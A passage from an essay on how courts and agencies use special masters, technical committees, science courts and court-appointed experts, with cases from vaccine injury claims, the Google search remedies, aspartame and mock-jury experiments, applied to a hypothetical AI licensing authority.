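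*La Buy* and the Microsoft ruling both rested on Rule 53, but Article III of the Constitution also limits the use of masters. It gives the judicial power of the United States to judges who hold office for life and whose pay Congress may not cut. These protections, which masters lack, make it easier to rule against powerful people. Farrell noted that retired judges who work as masters want further appointments, and that practising lawyers have reputations to protect with one side of the profession or the other.

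In *Stauble v. Warrob* (1992), a commercial dispute, a federal appeals court overturned a judgment because the trial judge had let a master decide who was liable over a party's objection. It held that no exceptional condition could justify this, because the Constitution forbids letting someone without an Article III judge's protections decide a fundamental question of liability. The court said masters may still help to work out remedies. The Supreme Court has been more accepting of magistrate judges, who also lack life tenure, as long as they work under the trial judge's total control and the trial judge makes the final decision.

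The limit therefore depends on what the judge does with the master's report. In a railway's tax case, *Burlington Northern v. Department of Revenue* (1991), the trial judge referred everything to a master and then approved the recommendations in a one-sentence order. The appeals court found nothing exceptional to justify the referral. A judge who adopts a master's finding on a disputed test should at least explain, in the judge's own words, why the objections to it failed. It would be sensible to do the same with a Rule 706 expert's opinion, but the law assumes that the judge has weighed that opinion like any other evidence.

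### The vaccine programme

Rule 53 applies unless a statute provides otherwise, and Congress has created permanent special masters for one scientific subject, vaccine injuries. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, people who believe a vaccine has injured them must claim compensation from the government before they can sue the manufacturer. The money comes from a tax on vaccines. FindLaw, quoting Reuters, put the fund at $2.5 billion in 2009 and the tax at 75 cents a dose. A special master of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims hears and decides each claim. A judge of that court may set aside the findings only if they are arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a much more deferential standard than Rule 53's. The Article III limit is weaker here because the claims are for federal money under a program Congress created, and the court's own judges serve fifteen-year terms.

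The programme's largest test was the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. By 2002, so many families were claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism that the masters decided to try the scientific question in a few representative cases. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims later put the total at about 5,000. According to *Omnibus Autism Proceeding*, an account on a government website, the masters consulted an informal advisory committee, then issued a general order in July 2002. The families' lawyers demanded documents from the government, which produced more than 218,000 pages.

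The families' first theory was that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some other vaccines. Three masters each heard one test case on this theory between June and November 2007, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The second theory, which blamed thimerosal alone, went to trial in three more cases in 2008. Their lawyers had planned to argue a third theory, which blamed the MMR vaccine alone, but dropped it because they had already presented most of the evidence.

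All six families lost. In the first group, decided on 12 February 2009, Special Master Hastings called the evidence "overwhelmingly contrary" to the claim. He found the government's experts "far better qualified, far more experienced, and far more persuasive" than the family's, as Courthouse News reported. Three different judges reviewed and upheld the rulings within six months, according to the court's list of decisions. Two families appealed again and lost in the Federal Circuit in 2010. The second group of families, who lost in March 2010, did not seek review, according to *Miller v. HHS*, a later autism case.

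The parties still brought their own experts, and the masters compared them as any trial judge would, with the advantage of hearing vaccine cases all the time. The procedure let one body of evidence serve thousands of claims, much as Judge Pointer's panel did for breast implants. Pointer's experiment lasted three years, but the masters took more than six to reach their first decisions. The Cedillos, the family in the lead case, filed their claim in 1998 and got their final answer twelve years later.

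### Technical committees in antitrust cases

Courts use technical outsiders most readily after they have decided who is liable, because someone must then check that the losing party obeys the judgment. Microsoft's later and larger antitrust case ended in 2002 with a judgment that set up a committee of three software experts, who were paid by Microsoft and had access to its source code. They could investigate complaints and advise the government, but they could not testify, and nobody could use their findings as evidence in court. They were inspectors and had none of a special master's judicial duties.

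In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued on 5 December, requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results. Before Google hands over data, the government must consult a new technical committee on how to protect users' privacy. The committee also helps to draft the licences and receives audits of competitors' use of Google's results, which is limited in the first year to 40 percent of their American queries.

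PYMNTS reported that members of the committee overseeing the Google search remedies need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI and behavioral science, must not have worked recently for Google or its rivals, and may see Google's source code. In January 2026, Judge Amit Mehta approved Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd as members, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). The government had proposed them, and Google did not object.

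It is less clear whom the committee works for. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) calls it an independent body of experts. Mehta wrote in his September 2025 opinion, which Picker (2025) reproduces in *Antitrust*, that it would assist both the plaintiffs and the court. But he also called it an "instrument" to help the Justice Department enforce the remedies, Courthouse News reported, while promising to hear any significant objections from Google. These roles can conflict. Someone who helps one side enforce an order has a stake in that side's success, so a judge should treat that person's advice as a party expert's, however distinguished the person is.

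In November 2026, the committee told Mehta that Google could share search results with generative AI companies while blocking "grounding", the use of results to support an AI model's answers. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) described the committee as appointed by the Justice Department. On 30 October, nearly a year after his judgment, Mehta had said that preparations for the remedies were dragging on, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026). Both sides have appealed, and they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (Koenig, 2026). Experts can settle how to share data safely, but either side can still contest whether Google should have to share it.

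### Choosing between a master and a Rule 706 expert

A master usually costs more than a Rule 706 expert when the parties dispute one important question. The parties must pay for the hearing before the master and then argue their objections before the judge, whereas the expert testifies at a hearing that would take place anyway. Farrell found the total cost of most references hard to establish. Some masters who supervised prisons and similar institutions cost more than $1 million a year, while a law professor who served for five years in a dispute over Medicare benefits had his fees capped at $5,000. Masters are better value for many small questions, such as the damages of 5,600 workers, which would otherwise take months of a judge's time.

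Speed varies just as much. The Supreme Court's opinion in *La Buy* quotes a chief justice of New Jersey who thought there was no better way of "putting a case to sleep" than to refer it to a busy lawyer. Some masters in school desegregation and prison cases have served for decades, and several people the Center interviewed suspected that everyone involved came to depend on the arrangement. A fixed end date can help before trial, but after trial it may encourage a defendant to wait until the master has gone.

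In principle, a master's work is easier to review than a Rule 706 expert's, because the parties get written findings and a record of the evidence, and they can object to a particular finding and require the judge to rule on it. A judge can follow or ignore a Rule 706 expert with much less explanation. But the parties can cross-examine the expert, and they normally cannot cross-examine a master. If a master with a doctorate in toxicology rejects a study because of something learned in the laboratory years ago, the report may not give that reason. The masters who circulated drafts partly solved this problem, because the parties could at least ask for the missing reason.

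In an AGI authority's suit over an unlicensed model, a judge would probably do better to decide liability with a Rule 706 expert's help and have a master handle related disputes, such as which files the company's lawyers may see. In a challenge to a licence refusal, the court would normally be limited to the administrative record, so a master would have no new facts to find, although reformers have proposed standing masters for environmental appeals. But the two sides might disagree about whether the authority had left an inconvenient test result out of the record, and a master with a security clearance could search the authority's files for it and report to the judge.

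## Holding a science court

Rule 706 experts, technical advisors and special masters all work for a judge in a lawsuit that has already begun. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist at the Avco Everett Research Laboratory in Massachusetts, designed the science court to help officials make policy. A panel of scientists, not lawyers, would hear both sides in public and then publish a statement of what was known and what was not.

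### Kantrowitz's proposal

Kantrowitz proposed the idea to a congressional committee in March 1967 and published it in *Science* the same year. He was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, which depend partly on new science and partly on moral or political choices. Whether to build a fleet of supersonic airliners, for example, depends on how badly their exhaust would damage the ozone layer and on how much damage people will accept for faster travel. Governments usually took such questions to a committee of scientific advisers. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members often arrived with their minds made up and did not have to answer to the public.

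He wanted officials to separate the scientific part of a decision from the rest, to keep the people who judged the science apart from those who argued a position, and to publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to scientific judgment.

In *The Science Court*, the sociologist Mazur (1993) recalled reaching nearly the same idea in 1973, after comparing the public disputes over nuclear power and fluoridation. In his version, the judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation might cause a given number of cancers, but they had no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for its electricity.

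Kantrowitz called his invention the Institution for Scientific Judgment. The science journalist Daniel Greenberg called it a "science court" in February 1976, and the *New York Times* followed with a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Mazur thought the name did lasting harm because it reminded people of Galileo's trial.

### The task force's procedure

In 1976 President Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. Its interim report appeared in *Science* that August.

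The process would start with an issue that some part of the government soon had to decide. Someone would then turn the issue into questions of fact. *Can Government Deal with Science?* (Martin, 1979), a lecture by a Michigan law professor, used saccharin as an example. The court could ask whether the sweetener causes cancer in people, to what degree and in what circumstances, but not whether the government should ban it.

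Each side would have an expert, called a case manager, to argue for it. Interested groups would apply for the role, and the court would choose among them much as the government chooses contractors. The judges would be at least three established scientists from neighboring fields. The task force excluded researchers working on the disputed subject and anyone biased towards one answer. A referee would keep order. The task force suggested a scientist for this job, with a lawyer as adviser, so that scientists would keep full responsibility for the procedure.

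The case managers would begin by exchanging written statements of fact, and the judges would check that none contained a value preference. Each would then accept or challenge the other's statements, and any statement that both accepted would go straight into the final report. Mazur thought this was the most important feature the task force added, because it would produce a list of agreed facts before anyone argued in front of the judges.

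The hearing would deal only with the challenged statements. Each case manager would present evidence and could cross-examine the other, aloud or in writing. The judges would then publish a report that sorted the statements into those neither side disputed, those on which the judges had reached a finding, and those with too little evidence for a finding. They could also suggest research that might fill the gaps. The task force admitted it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*), but it hoped to give officials a technical basis for urgent decisions that they could defend in public.

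The officials facing the decision would use the report, and legislators, journalists and voters could read it too. It would bind none of them, and Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, pointed out that it would have had no legal standing. For example, an official could read in the report that saccharin caused cancer in rats and still allow saccharin to be sold.

In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, arrived opposed to the plan but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had also endorsed one. Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford as president, and the plans for a full national experiment faded.

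### The Minnesota power line

The closest anyone came to holding a science court was in western Minnesota. In 1973 two electric utilities announced a 172-mile high-voltage power line. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways because it would be unsightly, and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas, so the utilities proposed routes that ran diagonally across farmers' fields.

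The governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court in March 1977, according to a news item printed alongside Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978). His staff had concluded from legislative hearings that people were arguing about compensation, whether the utilities had followed the law in choosing the route, and health and safety. They thought the courts should deal with compensation and the legislature with the choice of route, which left health and safety for the scientists. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it.

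The two sides could not agree on what the science court would consider. The utilities, like Governor Perpich, wanted it to consider only health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the state needed the line, where else it could go, the compulsory taking of land, and the effect on farming, and they wanted the governor to be the judge instead of scientists. Perpich rejected both of the farmers' requests in spring 1978, and the court never sat.

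Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, both at a local college, interviewed protesting farmers and concluded that health was not their main grievance. The farmers objected to giving up land without their consent for a public need they doubted. They had talked about health partly because the environmental impact process gave them somewhere to raise it, and partly because an uncertain danger is a good issue for organizing a protest. A special assistant to the governor said that health and safety were by far the major issues people voiced. Both accounts may be right, since people often argue in whatever terms the official process allows.

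The state also put the health question through its ordinary procedure. After public hearings, its environmental council rejected the claims of harm, and a three-judge panel and the state supreme court upheld the decision, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s, some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020). Opponents carried on, blocking surveyors and damaging equipment, and gunfire that the authorities attributed to them injured a guard. A December 1977 special issue of the protesters' newsletter, described in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, called for a science court evaluation and for a halt to construction, which would have helped the protesters whatever the scientists found.

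Banks concluded from the case that a science court could help when scientists disagree among themselves about a narrow regulatory question, but that it would come too late once the dispute had reached the public.

### The aspartame board

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further than Minnesota by completing a hearing before independent scientists, though not under Kantrowitz's rules. In July 1974 it approved aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by G. D. Searle, for uses such as chewing gum and breakfast cereal. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, objected, as did James Turner, a lawyer who also represented a consumer group. They gave up their right to request a formal hearing with legal procedures in exchange for the FDA's first Public Board of Inquiry, made up of three scientists from outside the agency.

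The board did not meet for more than five years. Investigators had found some of Searle's animal studies questionable, so the FDA suspended the approval in December 1975 and ordered an audit of 15 studies. University pathologists checked 12 and FDA staff checked the other three. The auditors found discrepancies but concluded that the studies were authentic.

Olney, Searle and the FDA's own food-safety staff, the Bureau of Foods, then nominated candidates. The acting commissioner chose a brain scientist and a nutritional biochemist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a pathologist from the University of California. The FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) sets out the questions for the board:

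- whether aspartame, alone or with the flavoring glutamate, posed a risk of contributing to mental retardation, brain damage or hormonal disorders;
- whether it might cause brain tumors in rats;
- whether, given the answers, the FDA should allow it, and if so with what conditions and labels.

Kantrowitz would have removed the last question because it asked scientists for a policy decision. The tumor question was on the list only because Olney had pressed for it and the commissioner at the time had agreed, against the Bureau's advice.

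The board heard three days of testimony in early 1980, mainly from Olney, Searle and the Bureau. That October it agreed with Searle and the Bureau that aspartame would not cause brain damage, but it sided with Olney on tumors. It found that the rat studies did not rule out that aspartame caused tumors and even suggested that it might. It therefore withdrew the approval until Searle had done more animal tests.

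Under FDA rules this was only an initial decision. Searle and the Bureau filed detailed objections, as did Olney on the brain-damage finding. In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, upheld the board on brain damage, reversed it on tumors, and approved the sweetener. UPI (1987) reported that three statisticians on the six-member team advising him thought Searle had not proved its product safe.

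The board and the commissioner agreed easily on the question of brain damage, where scientists could measure the relevant blood levels. Aspartame contains phenylalanine, an amino acid that is harmful at high levels in the blood. According to an estimate in the decision, an adult weighing 60 kilograms would have to drink about 24 liters of aspartame-sweetened drink in one sitting to reach the level considered unsafe for pregnant women.

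The tumor question was partly about evidence, such as how often that strain of rat develops brain tumors anyway, and partly about the law. The statute required Searle to show a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, so a finding that nobody knew whether aspartame caused tumors would have been enough to keep it off the market. The board and the commissioner could have agreed on what the rat data showed and still disagreed about how much doubt the statute allowed. A panel confined to facts would have reported the strength of the evidence and left the commissioner to decide whether it met the statute's standard, and he would have had to defend that decision as his own.

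Hayes's decision doesn't look like a cover-up, since he published long reasons and in 1987 GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the FDA had adequately followed its approval process. The FDA has since reviewed more than 100 studies of aspartame and still considers it safe for the general population, and the European Union's food-safety authority reached the same view in 2013. These reviews support the approval, though they don't settle who read the 1980 evidence better. More awkwardly, the agency's own staff argued one side before the independent panel, lost, and then asked the head of the agency to reverse the panel's decision. An AGI authority that set up a panel on the same terms would have the same power to overrule it.

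### Smaller trials

The Energy Department used a similar procedure in spring 1977 to compare eleven unconventional designs for a fusion reactor. Each design was defended by advocates, most of whom had worked on it. Critics looked for weak points in the physics and engineering, and a panel of physicists, reactor specialists and someone from the electricity industry scored the designs. The department chose this method because ordinary peer review would have taken too long. James Decker, who chaired the organizing committee, was generally pleased, although some critics hadn't understood their role or taken it seriously. He noticed that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that critics sometimes changed their minds when an advocate produced convincing evidence. Kantrowitz attributed the contrast with Minnesota to the department's power to impose the procedure, which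 the governor lacked.

At Syracuse University, Mazur tried the first stages of a science court on whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage lines harm health. Two scientists who warned of a hazard, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, gave him a list of factual claims. He sent it to their opponents, who complained that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents found most of it much improved. The two sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings for three years but had never put their disagreements to each other directly. One side discovered it had misunderstood the other's position. Mazur stopped there because he was now sure that the two sides could isolate the facts in dispute.

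Kantrowitz ran several hearings of his own at Berkeley and Dartmouth College, on the health effects of chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on whether the "Star Wars" missile defense could work. These were closer to college seminars than to trials. Students, professors and members of the public came to listen, and most apparently found the hearings educational. Kantrowitz also argued for a simpler rule, that any scientist who tells the public or officials about facts that bear on policy should be ready to answer questions from expert opponents.

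In all these university trials, the disputes that survived the exchange of statements were ones that nobody could settle with the available data. Mazur concluded that if judges will nearly always find the evidence insufficient, the process does not need them, and a referee can help the two sides write down what they agree and disagree on.

Field doubted this. People who benefit from the status quo usually bargain only when they might lose, so they may not negotiate until somebody has the power to declare the evidence inadequate. Breast-cancer screening offers some support for his view. In 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed a science court on routine X-rays, and he later reported that the possibility alone had led the medical societies to agree on guidelines.

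### Why no full science court has sat

The change of president in 1977 removed the proposal's sponsor, but it can't explain the proposal's fate in the decades that followed. Carter himself had spoken during the campaign of the need for objective evaluations of scientific evidence. Kantrowitz found that candidates readily promised a science court but, once elected, lost interest in anything that limited their freedom to state the facts as they wanted.

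In every trial that Mazur knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing and the side winning it had to be pushed into one. The winners apparently reasoned that a hearing could only weaken their position. Mazur noticed the same calculation in a patent lawyer's advice about settling disputes out of court. The lawyer suggested that someone with a weak patent should avoid an arbitrator who knows the technology and take a chance on an inexperienced judge.

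A science court also needs someone to convene it, pay for it and decide what it will discuss, and those powers usually belong to an official with a stake in the answer. Martin thought the full version was too grand for all but a few problems of national importance. By 1993 Mazur also saw less demand for it. Environmental groups had become professional lobbies that worked with the agencies, so technical disputes looked more orderly than in the 1970s, but he thought officials were resolving them no better.

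### Separating facts from values

Another reason the proposal failed, according to a 1993 report issued under Vice President Gore, was that scientific and policy issues probably cannot be separated. Critics had been making this objection since 1976. Casper argued that deciding which questions are significant is generally a political choice. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist, accepted that separation might work for simple measurements, but thought these were either uncontroversial or already handled well by other means.

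Even a well-chosen question can involve value judgments. A scientist who builds a mathematical model and lacks one of the figures has to assume a number. A cautious assumption and a hopeful one reflect different views of what to do when we don't know, and Martin considered this kind of policy choice the more insidious because it looks like part of the calculation. The aspartame case shows that value judgments can also enter through the amount of proof a decision-maker demands.

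Mazur granted that all human discussion involves values, but thought a science court needed to remove only those that lead supporters and opponents of a policy to different "facts". A value that both sides share can stay in the wording of a factual statement without harm. Removing the divisive values was never difficult in the trials. People who disagreed completely about what the government owed the residents of Love Canal could still ask whether the chemicals had made the residents ill. Kantrowitz gave Casper a related answer, that a forum could discuss any subject the farmers liked as long as the science court handled only its factual basis.

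The trials show that opponents can agree on how to word a factual question. They don't answer Casper's objection, because both sides in Minnesota understood the health question and the farmers thought it was the wrong one to ask. Someone with political authority therefore has to choose the question, and should take responsibility for it openly. The panel can deal with hidden assumptions by following Martin's advice to identify each one and explain how it affects the certainty of the answer.

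### Polarization, authority and losers

Several critics disliked the courtroom format. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, called adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding scientific truth, since its main purpose is a fair contest. Adversarial procedure is also expensive. Field mentions a notorious federal hearing, run much like a trial, on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 percent peanuts. The hearing lasted over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript.

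Supporters reply that experts in public controversies are already polarized, and a hearing makes them answer each other. Martin complained of reading two discussions that reached opposite conclusions without addressing each other's arguments, and he thought cross-examination was the best remedy. The trials mostly support this view, because the list of disagreements always shrank. But little depended on the outcome of a seminar at Dartmouth. With a valuable licence at stake, a company's lawyers would check every statement before its scientists conceded anything. Written questions and a strict limit on hearing time would reduce theatrics. Researchers have since run experiments on whether lay listeners learn the truth from experts who argue.

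Garfield (1989), in *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?*, was more worried about the panel's authority. In a 1987 essay reprinted there, he argued that it would have either too much or too little. Its findings might officially be advisory but dominate the political debate, which would let an unelected elite shape public decisions. But if nobody deferred to the panel, it would be just another advisory committee. The biologist Barry Commoner had raised a similar fear about an unelected elite.

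The aspartame board illustrates the second danger more clearly. Its three members were unanimous, but the commissioner overruled them nine months later. Journalists were still citing their vote in 1987 as a reason to doubt the approval. A panel's authority probably depends less on its name than on what the law requires an official to do with its findings. Congress could, for instance, require an agency head who rejects a finding to explain why in writing, which would give a reviewing judge specific reasons to examine.

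Garfield also found it hard to imagine the losing side "packing up its tent, and going home", and the record supports him. Minnesota's protesters ignored rulings by a state council and the courts, and objectors to aspartame were still litigating in the late 1980s. Supporters can answer that the science court exists to inform decision-makers, who need a usable answer whether or not the losers accept it. This argument works if someone has the power to act on the report. It is less convincing for a dispute like Minnesota's, where the governor also wanted the conflict to end.

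### Redesigning it

Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, took Kantrowitz's version as the best available model, suggested refinements, and worked through a hypothetical case. Two years later he no longer favored a new institution. He instead proposed a temporary task force to write general guidelines for finding scientific facts, and a permanent group to help each agency adapt them. Agencies would keep some form of cross-examination, label uncertainty and quantify it if possible, and use neutral referees. Martin thought officials would accept changes to their own procedures more readily than a new body that reduced their authority. He also described Washington lawyer Don Scroggin's "conflict-clarifying conference", in which a referee helps the two sides write a joint paper on what they agree about and why they still differ. This is similar to what Mazur later recommended, and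 to the joint statements that Australian judges get from opposing experts.

Jurs instead proposed a real court, whose rulings would have legal force. Congress would create a Court of Scientific Jurisdiction, a federal court under Article III of the Constitution, to take the most complex science and technology cases from generalist judges. He pointed to the success of specialist courts for bankruptcy, patents and business disputes. He also argued that *Daubert* and later cases had given trial judges more scientific work than they could do well. A specialist court would probably be faster and more consistent.

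But science is a much wider subject than patents or bankruptcy, and a judge with a doctorate in toxicology would understand a case about AI testing little better than any other judge. Jurs's court would also make binding decisions, while Kantrowitz's panel was fairly harmless because nobody had to obey it. If such a court reviewed agencies, its judges would have to resist substituting their own view of the science for the agency's. Generalist judges can do this more easily because they often have no view of their own.

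Zeynep Pamuk, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has proposed a version that does not separate facts from values. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she said that people cannot usefully debate the science apart from the policy it serves, and that a panel of only scientists is elitist. In her court, scientists would defend two opposing policies, such as strict and looser lockdowns in a pandemic, and question each other to bring out the uncertainties. A randomly selected jury of citizens would then choose which of the two policies to propose.

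Her main example is the advice on masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. American officials first said unanimously that masks did not help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. When the officials reversed their position in April 2020, many people did not trust the new advice. Pamuk accepts that public disagreement may make people think that scientists know nothing, but she argues that it also shows the limits of the disagreement, since a listener would notice that nobody on either side was calling vaccines hugely dangerous. She also concedes that her court would need citizens who understand science better than many do now.

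A citizen jury seems a reasonable way to advise a legislature on how much risk from AI to accept. It is poorly suited to a single agency decision, because by then the statute has already set the standard, and a jury that recommended its own policy would reopen a choice Congress had made.

### A worked example: can the model break into a hospital?

Suppose that an AGI authority's testers announce that a new model can break into hospital computer networks without human help, and the company that built it denies this. The testers gave the model 40 attempts on a copy of a real hospital's network, and it took control in nine of them. (The case and its figures are invented.)

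A claim that the model "can hack hospitals" would fail at the exchange of statements for the same reason Becker and Marino's first list did. The company's experts would ask which hospitals, how often and with what help. After a round or two of rewriting, the two sides might be left with something like the following.

| Proposed statement | What the panel could do with it |
|---|---|
| The model took control of the copied network in 9 of 40 attempts. | Record it as agreed, if the company accepts the test logs. |
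| In six of those nine, it used a password that the testers had left in a file by mistake. | Rule on it from the logs. |
| Its underlying success rate on this test is probably between 12 and 38 percent. | Rule on it. This is the usual 95 percent range for 9 successes in 40 independent attempts. |
| It would have succeeded as often without the password. | Make no finding, and suggest 40 more attempts with the file removed. |
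| It would succeed against a hospital whose staff watch for intruders. | Make no finding, because nobody has tested it, and describe a test that would help. |
| Criminals will attack more hospitals if the company releases the model. | Make no finding on the prediction, but rule on narrower facts behind it, such as how many hospitals use the same software. |
| Until someone tests a defended network, officials should assume that the model would succeed. | Refuse to rule, because this is a policy for acting in ignorance. |
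| A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five is too dangerous to release. | Refuse to rule, because this is a value judgment. |

The panel could rule only on statements narrower than the original claim, and some people would find its report disappointing. But the report would correct two likely mistakes. Officials who had read only the testers' announcement would learn that most of the successes involved a stray password, and those who had heard only the company's denial would learn that three successes did not.

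Even the first row depends on a choice, because the testers must have limited the time or money the model could spend on each attempt, and a more generous limit might have produced more successes. The right limit depends on which attackers officials are worried about, a bored teenager or a well-funded criminal gang. The panel could not choose between these attackers, but it should state the limit and say that the figure of nine depends on it.

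Kantrowitz wanted the hearing to be public, but that would be unwise if the evidence included working instructions for an attack. The panel could hear that evidence in a closed session and still publish nearly everything in the table. It would also have to work much faster than the aspartame inquiry, which took more than six years from the proposal for a board to the commissioner's decision. The exchange of statements should be the quickest part, since Mazur did it by sending a list back and forth. An authority in a hurry could stop there. If it finished the exchange before ruling on a licence, a reviewing judge could read the list of agreed and disputed facts in the administrative record.

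If the panel makes no finding, the judge would still need to know who has the burden of proof. Searle had to prove that aspartame was safe, so doubt counted against Searle. If the AGI statute put the same burden on the company, the missing test on a defended network would be a reason to refuse the licence, but it would be a reason to grant the licence if the authority had to prove danger. A generalist judge can work out who has the burden from the wording of the statute, without a scientist's help.

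## Testing whether expert help improves a layperson's decision

The science-court trials showed that opposing scientists can narrow a disagreement, but the organizers do not seem to have measured whether listeners came away with more accurate beliefs. The 1993 survey of judges found that most cases came out as the appointed expert advised, but nobody knows how often the expert was right. An experiment can test whether expert help improves decisions by giving it to one group but not to a similar group, then comparing their decisions on a question whose answer the researchers already know. Several of the best-known experiments on expert witnesses lack a known answer, so they show what sways people but not whether it sways them towards the truth.

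### Neutral experts and mock jurors

Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed a video of a reenacted rape trial to 686 registered voters, 540 who deliberated as jurors and 146 alternates who did not. Some heard an expert on rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of reactions that some psychologists describe in victims, and others heard an expert on a lie-detector test. The expert appeared either as a party's witness or as a neutral witness, and gave either one-sided or balanced testimony. A control group heard no expert.

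The jurors gave the neutral expert no more weight than the party's expert. They also did not think the trial less fair or the judge less competent when the expert was neutral. But the content of the testimony had less effect on deliberating jurors when the expert was neutral. They may have listened less critically to a witness nobody was attacking, which would be a poor result for a procedure meant to help them understand the evidence. The experiment had nine versions, so on average only about 60 deliberating jurors saw each one, and people who deliberate together influence each other's answers.

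Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, got a different result with a civil case about injuries from a car accident. In some versions, each side called its own medical expert. In others, a court-appointed doctor also testified and agreed with one side. The mock jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favored a corporate defendant. Cooper and Hall discussed this deference as a mental shortcut, in which people judge a message by its source instead of working through the argument.

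The different designs may explain the conflict. In the car accident case each side had one doctor, so the side that the court's expert agreed with had two against one. Some jurors may have been counting witnesses. A judge who appoints a Rule 706 expert usually creates the same situation, so Cooper and Hall's version is closer to practice. The exception for corporate defendants suggests that jurors stop counting witnesses when they dislike the result, rather than because they have checked the expert's reasoning.

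The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, describes an experiment by Schweitzer in which a forensic scientist's experience seemed to influence mock jurors more than whether anyone had validated the method. But the scientist's experience did not seem to change their verdicts.

### Experts who do not know who hired them

Lawyers choose party experts who will help them, and this affects the results. Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested blinding as a remedy in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*. A lawyer asks an intermediary for a type of expert, such as a heart surgeon. The intermediary picks one, sends the case file and pays for a written opinion without revealing which side asked.

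As background, Robertson and Yokum cite a comparison of radiologists in asbestos cases. Those working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for supposedly independent radiologists. The second group's independence is questionable because the research was done for defense lawyers.

A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. The researchers randomly presented the patient's expert, the doctor's expert or neither as blinded. Jurors found the blinded expert significantly more credible. Presenting the patient's expert as blinded doubled the odds of a verdict for the patient, and presenting the doctor's expert as blinded halved them. Simulated damages rose or fell by more than $100,000.

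Unlike most mock trials, this one had something like a right answer, because the researchers had written negligent care into the story. Only 46 percent of the jurors in the control group found negligence. Doubling the odds would raise that figure to about 63 percent, and halving them would lower it to about 30 percent. Labeling an expert as blinded therefore made the jurors about 17 percentage points more accurate when that expert was on the correct side, and about 16 points less accurate when the expert was on the wrong one.

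The researchers assigned the "blinded" label at random, so it carried no information about who was right. In real cases a blinded expert might be right more often than a hired one, which would make trusting the label sensible, but the experiment cannot show whether this is so. That is a serious limit on the result, though perhaps not a fatal one for the method. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, a later book chapter, extended the work to criminal verdicts and to civil juries that deliberated. Blinding again made experts much more credible to the civil juries. In the criminal trial, a blinded expert made an acquittal more likely when testifying for the defense but gave the prosecution no similar advantage.

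*Blinded Experts*, a Civil Jury Project guide that promotes blinding to litigators, explains that a lawyer who dislikes the blinded expert's opinion can drop it and hire an ordinary expert, and that the other side will generally never know. The intermediary certifies that it consulted only one blinded expert for that client, which stops a lawyer from ordering opinions until a favorable one arrives. But the jury still sees only the opinions that helped the side that ordered them. A judge could fix this by requiring both sides to disclose every blinded opinion they had ordered.

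### Useful reliance and mere deference

The malpractice experiment suggests a better measure than persuasiveness. Researchers should compare how much accuracy people gain when the expert is right with how much they lose when the expert is wrong. People who simply defer have the largest possible gains and losses in accuracy, while those who use the expert well follow good advice much more often than bad.

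Suppose a judge has to answer 100 yes-or-no technical questions and would get 60 right alone. An expert advises on all of them and is right on 80. For simplicity, assume the judge's unaided success rate is 60 percent whether or not the expert is right. The table compares three ways of deciding.

| | Correct when the expert is right (80 questions) | Correct when the expert is wrong (20 questions) | Total correct |
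|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| The judge always follows the expert | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The judge weighs the advice, following it 90 percent of the time when it is right and 50 percent when it is wrong | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The overall change in accuracy is the share of questions the expert gets right times the gain, minus the share the expert gets wrong times the loss. For the judge who always follows the expert, the gain is 40 percentage points and the loss is 60, so the change is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60, or 20 points. For the judge who weighs the advice, it is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10, or 22 points.

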